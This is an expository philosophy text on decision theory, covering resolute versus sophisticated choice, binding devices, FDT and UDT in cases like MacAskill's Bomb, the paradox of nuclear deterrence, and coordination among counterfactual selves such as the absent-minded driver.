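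The farmer, however, is not weak-willed, and his case raises a more basic objection. When the time comes to help his neighbour, his own crops are already in the barn, and it is hard to see how a plan he made in the past gives him a reason to do anything now. Parfit raises this objection against Gauthier's view that someone whose threat has failed to deter should carry it out anyway. The threat's value may have depended on her willingness to carry it out, but Parfit asks why she should remain faithful to it now. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) add that resolute choice leaves too little room for agency at the moment of acting, and makes the agent look like a machine locked into its plan.

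McClennen's reply is pragmatic. The objection assumes that only future consequences can give an agent reasons, which is the view he rejects. That view also leaves those who hold it worse off. The sophisticated farmer and the resolute farmer want the same things, and their preferences never change, yet the resolute farmer ends up with 6 and the sophisticated farmer with only 5. McClennen wrote that he was arguing for rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability". He thinks the resolute agent can see the other option and intentionally acts on his earlier resolve, rather than following it like a machine.

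Gauthier defends a similar conclusion by asking what the farmer must believe when he gives his word. If the farmer thinks that helping is the better course today but that leaving will be better in two weeks, he expects to leave, so he cannot sincerely promise to help. He can give his word only if he thinks that in two weeks he will have better reason to help than to leave.

An objector may say that the farmer should therefore talk himself into this belief even though it is false, much as Parfit's householder takes the drug. Gauthier answers that this treats acts too much like beliefs. A false belief stays false however people reason and however useful it is, but he sees no standard for acts that is similarly independent of how people reason. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible,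 such as the farmer's giving his word. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it.

This is a better defence than the linking premise. It explains why the demon's bow tie is irrelevant, and it may also answer the drug example, since a man who burns his manuscripts to preserve them is hardly deliberating. Parfit had finished his paper in 1994 and did not take Gauthier's latest work into account. But a follower of CDT will say that acts can be judged on their own after all, by what they would bring about from now on. By that standard the farmer should leave for Florida. Gauthier cannot refute this by pointing out that followers of CDT harvest alone, because they already accept that.

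### Which plans should an agent keep?

Nobody thinks that an agent should keep every plan. Gauthier imagines that he sincerely promises to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, but has forgotten that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the other person, it is rational to break the promise.

Gauthier holds that it is rational to keep an assurance if, when the time comes, the agent expects keeping it to leave him better off than if he had given no assurance at all. He does not also require that the assurance was rational to give, because that would excuse agents from promises they made by mistake. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that he should have known the seller would let go for $50. If he had to keep only the promises that it was rational to make, he could take the goods and pay nothing, and nobody who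 knew that he reasoned this way would sell him anything. Under Gauthier's test, he should pay the $100 if the goods are worth more than that to him. By the same test, the man with the interview should stay at home.

The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a different test. He starts from the fact that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in as they go (Bratman 2009, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*). According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman found both of the usual theories inadequate. Resolute choice is too restrictive, because agents sometimes ought to respond to a new ranking of their options, and sophisticated choice cannot explain why they sometimes ought not to. Under Bratman's test, as described in the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an agent should stick to a resolution if, at the end of the plan, he would be glad to have stuck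 to it and would regret not having done so.

*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) calls a similar standpoint "twice-future" because it belongs to a later self who looks back at both the self who plans and the self who acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Bratman allowed for misguided regret, so his test has exceptions. Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017) focuses on the regret of an agent who looks back and wonders how he could ever have trusted his intention.

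Both tests work well for someone saving for retirement. Saving leaves her better off than if she had never made a plan, and in old age she would regret having spent the money. The tests give different answers when the agent has already received the benefit.

| Case | Gauthier's test | Bratman's test |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, fare of $1,000 | Pay, because without the promise he would have died | Keep the money, because he would not regret having it |
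| Toxin | Drink, because a million dollars is worth a day of illness | Don't drink, because he would not regret staying well |
| Counterfactual mugging, agreed before the toss | Refuse, because paying leaves him $100 worse off than never agreeing | Refuse, because he would not regret keeping $100 |

The table assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes and would feel no guilt. Under Bratman's test, the traveller has nothing to regret if he keeps the fare, because he will be alive at the end of the plan whether he pays or not. Gauthier's test compares the whole plan with no plan, so it counts the rescue. Under this test, he should also turn down the enemy's $50 million, because paying the fare still leaves him far better off than if he had promised nothing and died. He should still refuse a fare of $1,200,000.

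In Nesov's story, the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so he has no plan to keep. To give him the best chance of passing the two tests, the last row of the table assumes that he agreed to pay before the toss, when the agreement was worth $4,950 to him. He still fails both. The agent applies Gauthier's test when he acts, and by then the coin has landed tails and he has gained nothing. Followers of UDT would pay, because they still judge the plan as they would have before the toss.

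This is awkward for Gauthier because his argument about the overpriced goods seems to apply to bets too. If a man bets $100 on a coin and loses, paying leaves him worse off than if he had never bet, so by Gauthier's test he may refuse. Nobody who knew this would bet with him, even on terms that suited them both. Gauthier admits that his account cannot remove every conflict of this kind. He concludes that, because people deliberate at different times and from different perspectives, they cannot always expect acting on their reasons to make their lives go as well as possible.

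Resolute choice has a related limit. Greene points out that McClennen's agent gains nothing when a prediction comes without warning, because he had no chance to make a resolution beforehand. In a footnote, McClennen left open the possibility that an agent could act on the resolution he would have made if he had thought about it earlier, but he did not develop the idea. Greene proposes that agents should follow the plans that would have been best at the beginning, whether or not they adopted them.

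### Blaming the lack of a binding device

Defenders of ordinary decision theory instead attribute the traveller's trouble to his inability to bind himself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne made the general case for this in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). One of their examples, which Meacham retells, is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and gets through them all in two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to Eve, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her.

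No single piece affects whether Eve takes infinitely many, so she gains by taking each one, whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that rational agents who cannot bind themselves are exploited in certain situations, but do not regard this inability as a defect.

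Meacham generalizes their conclusion into the principle that a strange result doesn't count against a decision theory if the theory gives that result only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He thinks we should reject this principle. An Eve who can bind herself has options that the original Eve lacks, so she faces a different problem. Even if a theory would serve her well in that problem, this doesn't justify the advice it gives the original Eve.

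The excuse isn't reasonable, because not every theory leads Eve to disaster. Meacham constructs one, cohesive decision theory, that lets her stop in time. An agent who follows it does whatever she would have bound herself to do given her initial beliefs. She doesn't need a binding device, unusual willpower or an earlier resolution. The theory is close to UDT.

Meacham also shows that the principle helps CDT less than its defenders might hope. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a follower of EDT who could bind himself in advance would bind himself to leave the $1,000, so the principle excuses his losses when he cannot. But if the predictor in the ordinary version made her prediction before the agent was born, a follower of CDT would see no point in binding himself, since nothing he does now can change the prediction. He would miss out on the million even with a binding device,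 so the principle does not excuse his loss.

Greene objects that the explanation proves too much. The driver leaves people behind because she expects them to keep the money. The traveller would also survive if he were charming enough to get a lift from anyone, but nobody would say that she leaves people behind because they lack charm.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, is more sympathetic to binding. He agrees that an agent who knows about Newcomb's problem in advance should bind himself to take only the closed box if he can. But he denies that this makes taking one box a rational choice, because binding turns the agent's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent would need a capacity to bind itself, which he attributes to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne.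 In the passage that Meacham quotes, however, they say that lacking this ability is not a deficiency.

Part of the trouble is that "binding" can mean two things. Meacham distinguishes an agent who has an extra option, which takes her straight to the outcome of a plan, from an agent who has enough willpower to do whatever she planned. He argues that Arntzenius and his co-authors must mean the extra option, because an agent who used willpower to carry out a plan that conflicted with standard decision theory would no longer be following the theory. McClennen's resolute agent is closer to the one with willpower. McClennen and Schwarz would agree that the traveller might hand over the money, but they disagree about whether doing so could be a rational decision once he is in town and knows he could keep the money.

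### Does doing better show that a theory is right?

Most of the case for paying is that payers survive and refusers usually die. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended CDT, summed up the challenge as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" They answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Meacham finds this reply consistent but unpersuasive, because it already assumes that the people who got rich were irrational.

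Greene adds that it misdescribes what the predictor rewards. Suppose a follower of CDT would feel so guilty about cheating his rescuer that paying her once he reaches town would be his best option. Paying is then rational by his own theory, and the driver, predicting that he will pay, picks him up. If she could see that he would irrationally keep the money despite the guilt, she would leave him behind. Her decision depends on whether he will pay, whatever his reasons.

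A better reply is that the results depend on the case. Meacham describes one, due to Arntzenius, in which followers of CDT do better than followers of EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether he will win it. If he is going to win, he would rather win $2 than $1, and if he is going to lose, he would rather lose $1 than $2. A follower of EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor's announcement, since it has no effect on the game, so he always bets on the Yankees and expects to win $7.

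This counts against EDT but not against choosing policies in advance, since the best policy is also to bet on the Yankees. Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge does count against choosing policies in advance. The agent may take a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A demon has worked out what he would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and she put a million dollars in the closed box if he would take both boxes in that problem, and nothing if he would take only one. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon, but people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, while people who would take two get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this demon less fair than the original predictor.

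Suppose a person will face one of the two problems, and the demon and the predictor never err. A disposition to take one box is then better only if the chance of facing Newcomb's Revenge is below about 49.97%, so the original problem must be at least slightly more common.

In our world, problems that reward trustworthy people are probably more common than problems that reward untrustworthy ones. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people constantly judge each other's character to decide how far to trust them, whereas demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare. The driver wants her fare, so she has good reason to prefer passengers who will pay. Greene makes a similar case, with examples such as parole hearings and security clearances. He argues that the problem can even arise within a single person. A runner who cannot face his usual four laps may promise himself to do only three,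 but if he predicts that he will run the fourth anyway, the promise won't get him to start. Schwarz replied to the commenter that such problems may be less common than they look, because real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, which may give them ordinary reasons to keep their word.

Suppose, though, that payers do come out ahead on average. Greene would conclude that paying is rational, because he thinks being rational means reliably getting what one values, given what one believes. Parfit would conclude only that the disposition to pay is useful, which he never denied. A traveller who agreed with Parfit could still become a payer, but he would have to dispose himself to do something he considered irrational. Gauthier thought that in at least some cases nobody could form such an intention. Parfit thinks people sometimes can, though they may need drugs or hypnosis,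 and he grants that intending to pay might be easier for someone who believed paying was rational.

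## Must the agent comply even when it will lose its life or gain nothing?

A traveller who pays $1,000 in town, or who turns down $50 million there, is alive because he is the sort of person who pays. The policy rule also applies to agents who gain far less from their commitments. It can require them to give up their lives, or to do terrible harm after the commitment has failed to do any good. Critics of FDT think cases like these show the theory is wrong.

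### A thousand dollars in plain view

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the policy rule requires an agent who sees both boxes full to leave the $1,000 behind. This costs him little, because T is $1,000 and he will be a millionaire either way.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think the agent should take both boxes. They reply that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they knew about the problem in advance. If it is rational to bind yourself, they argue, it is rational to act predictably as though you had. This inference resembles Gauthier's linking premise, and Parfit's objection applies to it too. They also appeal to the principle that a rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off. A follower of EDT violates this principle when he pays for a blindfold.

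They rely most on the fact that people who leave the $1,000 tend to end up richer. They say it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents should hide from their children. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), replies that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else.

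Schwarz points out that who ends up richer depends on which people we compare. Among people who see two full boxes, those who take both get $1,000 more. The same is true among people who see that the second box is empty. Those who would leave the $1,000 end up richer only when we compare everyone who takes part, because they get nearly all the full boxes. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should care about this wider comparison, but he denies that someone already looking at the boxes should use it to decide what to do.

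Schwarz calls FDT's advice "insane", and his clearest example is a blackmail case in which more is at stake. The victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. A victim who follows FDT refuses to pay, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse, and he is ruined. Schwarz objects that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. But he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

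### The bomb

MacAskill's own example, Bomb, puts the agent's life at stake. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but he has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor who died long ago simulated him to predict which box he would take. She put a bomb in the left box if she predicted he would take the right one, and left it empty otherwise. She gets only one prediction in a trillion trillion wrong. She left a note explaining that she predicted he would take the right box and so put the bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe. He has a happy life, and he will never meet another agent or face another choice that anyone has predicted.

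Let V be the value of his life in dollars and ε the predictor's error rate. Suppose that she predicted what he would do on seeing a bomb, and that he would take the left box if he found it empty. If his policy is to take the left box even when he sees a bomb in it, he dies only if she makes a mistake, so his expected loss is εV. If his policy is to take the right box when he sees a bomb, he pays $100 unless she makes a mistake, so his expected loss is (1 − ε) × $100. The left-box policy is better when

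V < $100 × (1 − ε)/ε.

With MacAskill's error rate, the limit is about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If a trillion trillion people followed the left-box policy, on average one of them would burn to death and each of the others would save $100. In the next table, the agent values his life at $10 million.

| Predictor's error rate | Expected loss from the left-box policy | Expected loss from the right-box policy |
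|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | about $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | about $100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | about $100 |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | less than a trillionth of a cent | $100 |

At this value of life, the left-box policy is better only if the predictor's error rate is below about 1 in 100,000. If it were only as accurate as the hitchhiker's driver, followers of UDT and FDT would take the right box like everyone else.

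MacAskill thinks the agent should obviously take the right box. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of his situation and of what each act would bring him should choose the act that brings him the most. A follower of FDT breaks this principle by taking the left box, but he also breaks it by leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, and so does the traveller who pays his driver. MacAskill accepts this. He favours what he calls global CDT, which assesses dispositions and acts separately by their consequences, so it can be right to be a person who pays and still irrational to pay. Bomb therefore adds no new principle to the case against FDT. Its force comes from the size of T, although the ex ante calculation already includes the agent's death at its full value, multiplied by a tiny probability.

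The researcher Abram Demski defends the left-box policy on these grounds. He compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then says the bet was irrational. But the gambler has already lost his money, while the agent can still take the right box and live. The comparison leaves out this difference, which is what troubles the critics.

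MacAskill also objects to judging acts by what the agent believed before learning anything. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has tasted both kinds and prefers hummus, should order hummus. Demski agrees that she should, but a policy can depend on what she learns, and the policy that looks best in advance is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. Agents who follow the policy rule therefore usually use new information in the ordinary way. They act against it in cases like Bomb, where the predictor's forecast of their response helped determine what they now see.

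### Should he believe the note?

MacAskill's story doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. One commenter pointed out that if it saw an empty left box, it would naturally take that box, so the real agent would find a bomb there only if the predictor had made a mistake. Such a predictor never considered what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. The agent therefore loses nothing ex ante by taking the right box when he sees a bomb in the left one, and a follower of UDT would do so.

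If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether he is the simulation. The commenter thought that a purely selfish agent should still take the right box. If he is the simulation, he will cease to exist as soon as he chooses, so his choice matters to him only if he is the real person. Someone else replied that the same agent, before opening his eyes, would want to bind himself to take the left box. Selfishness therefore doesn't remove the conflict between his judgements before and after he opens his eyes.

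Another reply in the same discussion was that the agent is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to have witnessed such a rare error. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the story is false, and that if it is false, the left box contains a bomb half the time, whatever the agent would do. If someone who always takes the left box sees a bomb there, a false story is about 500 trillion times as likely as a genuine error.

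This possibility also matters when the agent chooses a policy in advance, because following the left-box policy in a false story gives him an even chance of dying for no benefit. If he values his life at $10 million, the left-box policy is worse once the probability of a false story exceeds about 1 in 50,000. Probably no one could be confident enough that the story is true to put the probability below that, because checking the predictor's claimed error rate directly would mean watching trillions of trillions of predictions. In real life, then, UDT implies that its follower should take the right box.

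A critic can restore the problem with more modest numbers. Suppose the right box costs $100,000 and the predictor is wrong once in a thousand. If the agent values his life at $10 million, the left-box policy has an expected loss of $10,000, compared with $99,900 for the right-box policy. The left-box policy remains better as long as the probability that the story is false is below about 1.8%. An agent might reasonably be that confident in the story, and the policy rule would then require him to take the box with the bomb. MacAskill's objection therefore still applies, even though doubting the story answers his original example.

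### Loyalty to a past self

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that defenders of FDT could stop claiming that it is rational to take the bomb. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should make their future selves act irrationally. On this view, an agent makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to, and later keeps it out of loyalty to his past self. Schmied claims that the agent will do what FDT recommends without having to believe that his choice changes the past. He offers this as a way to make FDT's recommendations easier to accept, but says it is not the account he prefers.

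In Bomb*, Schmied's rewrite of the case, the predictor has explicitly forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and taking the right box sets off a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. Schmied's agent works out what he would have committed to, panics and reaches for the right box. He stops with his hand inches away because he can't betray himself, and eventually takes the left box and dies.

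MacAskill would also say that the disposition may be good even though the act is irrational. Schmied thinks global CDT is too limited, because an agent can't shape his dispositions in advance to suit situations he never anticipated. One commenter objected that Schmied gives up the word "rational" too soon, since decision theorists might still find an account on which people should always do what is rational.

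Loyalty might also change what the agent wants. Schmied's agent thinks he would hate himself for taking the right box. If he would rather burn to death than live with that, a follower of CDT with the same feelings would also take the left box, and he would have no temptation to resist. Bomb* tests the commitment only if he would prefer, all things considered, to live with the guilt.

Schmied believes people can make such a commitment, and compares it to telling yourself to get up early and then getting up even though you don't feel like it. The example shows that a decision can influence later behaviour when T is small, but is weak evidence about what someone would do when T is their life. Schmied says that whether anyone could follow the principle as far as Bomb* "is an empirical question".

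Seeing the bomb would give the agent some evidence about whether he will take the left box. Suppose that before entering the room he thought there was a one in a million chance that he would lose his nerve and take the right box. The predictor almost always puts a bomb in front of people who would do that, and almost never in front of anyone else. Once he sees the bomb, it is about a million trillion times more likely that he will lose his nerve than that she has made a mistake. He should therefore expect to take the right box, however firmly he endorses taking the left one.

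### The paradox of deterrence

An agent that threatens retaliation has to carry it out only if the threat fails to deter, and doing so can destroy far more than the agent's own life. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka imagined a nation that can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and slow the world's recovery, and the added fallout might destroy the human race. The nation knows that retaliating would be wrong if deterrence failed.

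These facts cast doubt on the wrongful intentions principle, as the doctoral dissertation *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989) calls it. According to this principle, if it is wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to intend to do it if those circumstances arise. Kavka rejected the principle for cases like this one. In a later book chapter, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he argued that such an "evil" intention may prevent a serious offence without harming anyone.

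A threat can be worth making even though carrying it out would be a disaster. Suppose an attack causes 100 units of harm and retaliation adds another 900, counting all the harm the defender cares about, including harm to people in other countries.

| Policy | Chance of attack | Total loss if attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no threat | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Sincerely intend to retaliate | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

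Once an attack has happened, the defender can lose 100 by holding back or 1,000 by retaliating, so T is 900. The sincere threat still halves the expected loss, and it would be worth making as long as retaliating added less than 1,900 to the defender's loss. A bluff that deterred equally well would be better, with an expected loss of 1, but the paradox arises only where bluffing doesn't work. The table leaves out rivals who race to commit first.

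Philosophers have drawn three different conclusions. Anthony Kenny thought that the nation should not form the intention to retaliate. Kroon reports in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that Kenny considered even a willingness to retaliate gravely immoral. Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it. Dworkin made a similar argument about permissibility in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), where he held that someone who makes a legitimate threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out. Kavka held that it can be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it.

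The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He rejected Gauthier's charge that this position is inconsistent, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. He thought it sad that the first act, which is right, may cause the second, which is wrong. If the officers who would launch the missiles had formed such an intention because nothing else would protect their country, he thought they would have done right and would be ready to do wrong. He saw no need for a single verdict on them.

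Lewis also considered an argument that could have helped Gauthier. To give yourself an intention, you have to give yourself a desire that would move you to act on it. Acting on the intention then satisfies that desire, so retaliating may be rational after all. Lewis replied that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy the new desire but frustrate most of the defender's other desires, including whatever concern for human life led him to try deterrence.

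### After deterrence has failed

Under the policy rule, whether the defender should retaliate depends partly on why deterrence failed. Suppose the attacks in the 1% are all accidental launches, which no threat could have prevented. If the defender can reliably recognise an accident, his best policy is to retaliate only against deliberate attacks. This deters deliberate attackers just as well, and his expected loss falls from 10 to 1 because he never has to retaliate. This exception is unsafe if an enemy could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

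A similar exception would defeat the purpose of the commitment in Bomb. An agent committed to the left box might decide to take the right one whenever the predictor has wrongly predicted his choice. But the only sign of her mistake is the bomb, so he would take the right box whenever he saw one, and she would predict that.

If the enemy attacked because he misjudged the defender's resolve, the policy rule requires retaliation. A follower of UDT would retaliate because the policy's expected loss was 10 rather than 20, even though retaliating now means losing 1,000 instead of 100. A follower of CDT would hold back. An attack can also cast doubt on the original estimate of how well the threat would deter. If the real chance of attack despite the threat was 5% rather than 1%, the policy's expected loss was 50, which is more than the 20 expected without it, so it was never worth adopting.

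Lewis denied that American nuclear deterrence posed this problem, because he thought no commander could ever know that retaliation would be useless. After a large attack, the commander would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. He would not know how much of his country would survive, or whether the enemy had already done all the damage it could. A counterattack might destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired, or help to stop the war, but it might also provoke another attack and kill vast numbers of people for nothing.

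Lewis concluded that the officers should intend to counterattack only if, and only as far as, it would be right. He believed that an arsenal like the American one would frighten the enemy enough even so. Suppose that a justified counterattack adds nothing on balance to the defender's loss. With the invented numbers, the restricted intention is then better than the unrestricted one as long as it keeps the chance of attack below 10%. Lewis's solution therefore depends on how easily people are deterred. If only a promise of useless destruction would keep the chance of attack that low, the paradox would return.

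### Promises and threats

The traveller's promise and the defender's threat were both worth making, and under the policy rule both agents should follow through. But the traveller pays because his promise worked and he is alive, while the defender retaliates because his threat failed. Under the test Gauthier adopted in 1994, only the traveller should follow through, because paying still leaves him better off than if he had never promised. The defender who retaliates loses 1,000, when he would have lost at most 100 without the threat. He is in much the same position as Nesov's agent after the coin lands tails, since each would have benefited only if events had gone differently. So someone can think the traveller should pay without thinking the defender should retaliate.

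Promises and threats also differ in how often they have to be carried out. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a traveller who would pay has to do so in 99 cases out of 100. A defender with a 1% chance of being attacked will probably never have to retaliate. He could spend decades sincerely believing that he would, without anyone, including himself, finding out whether he was right.

The moral difference is larger. A driver who gets her fare is better off, and she agreed to the arrangement. Lewis thought American retaliation would mostly harm people who obeyed the Soviet government out of fear, and he regarded them as its victims. The defender's T includes their deaths only if he cares about them. If 850 of the 900 in the example is harm to foreign civilians and he is indifferent to it, T falls to 50 and the threat becomes much easier for him to carry out. His enemies would then have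 more reason to believe him, though the retaliation would kill just as many people.

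## Why is it hard to get every counterfactual self to follow the best policy?

A policy assigns an act to every situation, but an agent carries it out one situation at a time. Much of a policy's value can come from acts that nobody ever performs. For example, a nation's threat to retaliate deters an attack only because of what the nation would do if attacked, and if the threat works, the nation never has to retaliate. A counterfactual self is the agent as it would be in a situation that might have arisen, whether or not it does. A self who faces a bill knows what paying would cost, but a different self may get the benefit. An accurate predictor may even withhold a reward because of what a self who never exists would have done.

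The hitchhiker's policy requires only one costly act, in town. A policy that works only if several selves follow it can fail even if they all reason carefully and want the same thing.

### The absent-minded driver

In the simplest case, the selves cannot tell which one they are. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine an absent-minded man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another, so he cannot plan to continue at the first and leave at the second. If he has to settle on one act for both exits, his best plan is to continue, which is worth 1.

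When he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, since he planned to continue. The expected payoff from leaving seems to be ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice what the motel is worth. But he would have reasoned the same way at the first exit, so a driver who acts on this reasoning always leaves there and gets 0. If he notices this, he concludes that he must be at the first exit and should continue. But if he plans to continue, leaving looks better again. He has learned nothing that explains his change of mind, because he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

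He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3. Its value is then 4/3.

Whether he will stick to this plan depends on what he thinks he controls. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at any exit he should be 60% confident that it is the first. If he thinks he can now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, then by Piccione and Rubinstein's formula he would lower p to 1/3. If he did that at both exits, his expected payoff would be only 1.

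Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox, because the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him and should treat his behaviour at the other one as fixed. Leaving now is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, for a weighted average of 1.6. Any probability of continuing at this exit therefore gives him the same expected payoff, so he has no reason to abandon the plan or to prefer it.

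Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded, and in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a survey of the replies, they asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances later. If he assumes instead that he will also follow his new choice at any later exit, the only plan he would not want to revise is to leave at each exit with probability 5/9. Before he sets out, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the best plan's 4/3.

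CDT and EDT differ on what a change of mind involves. Suppose the driver planned to leave at every exit, so he knows he is at the first. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that under CDT he can suppose he continues just this once and leaves at the next exit, which would take him home. Under EDT, continuing now is evidence that he will continue next time too, so he expects to end up at the motel. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the two choices are correlated simply because his memory is imperfect. He differs in this from most counterfactual selves, who know which situation they are in.

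### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, only the tails self pays and only the heads self can benefit. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma gives both selves both roles. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin and tells the agent how it landed. Whatever the result, Omega asks for $100, and gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that he would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

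| The agent's policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Refusing saves the heads self $100, whatever the agent would have done on tails. The tails self can reason the same way about heads. If both refuse, the agent gets nothing, but if both had been willing to pay, he would have been $9,900 better off however the coin landed.

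A common reason for refusing to pay in Nesov's case is that once the coin has landed, only possibilities consistent with the result should count. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets nothing if he follows this principle after either result and treats what he would have done had the coin landed the other way as fixed. This doesn't show that he should pay Nesov's Omega, because an agent who pays on tails in Nesov's case never gets anything back.

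### Stable but inferior policies

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, each self is tempted to refuse to pay. Selves can also settle on a bad policy even if none of them would be tempted to break a good one. This can happen in an invented variant where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays the $10,000 only if both selves would pay.

| The agent's policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
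|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $0 |
| Pay only on tails | $0 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Either self would lose $9,900 by changing its mind alone if both would otherwise pay, and $100 if neither would. Both policies are therefore stable, so an agent who starts out refusing and reconsiders one situation at a time can keep refusing forever, even though every self would prefer the policy of paying.

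Willpower would not help the agent, because the heads self is not tempted to refuse if it trusts the tails self to pay. Paying is worthwhile for the heads self if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the tails self would pay. But if it is certain that the tails self would refuse, it has no reason to pay.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a forgetful player. She earns 5 by choosing left, then right, then X, and 1 by choosing right immediately and then Y. Every other path earns her nothing. She cannot tell her first choice of direction from her second, and by the time she chooses between X and Y she has forgotten how she got there.

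If her policy is to choose right and then Y, she earns 1. If she switched only from Y to X, she would earn nothing, and changing how she chooses a direction would not help while she still chose Y. She could average 5/4 by tossing a coin between left and right and always choosing X, but that requires changing both parts of her policy together.

The same paper shows that even finding the best policy can be very hard. A computer can find it efficiently for a player who remembers everything. For a forgetful player, deciding whether any policy reaches a given average payoff is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is true even if the player never confuses an earlier choice with a later one in the same game. Improving a policy in small steps, as many learning algorithms do, is easier but can stop at an inferior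 policy.

### Not knowing which self one is

A follower of CDT may act differently if he is unsure which self he is. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates him, and he thinks he is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If he is the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If he is the real person, taking only that box loses him $1,000. By causal reasoning, he therefore expects to win $499,500 more by taking one box than by taking both, provided his simulated self cares about what the real one wins.

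In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this idea extends. They let the agent reason as though he might be anything whose behaviour depends on his policy, such as a predictor making a forecast or a twin making a choice. Roughly, he gives more credence to being something that acts more often or whose behaviour responds more strongly to small changes in his policy.

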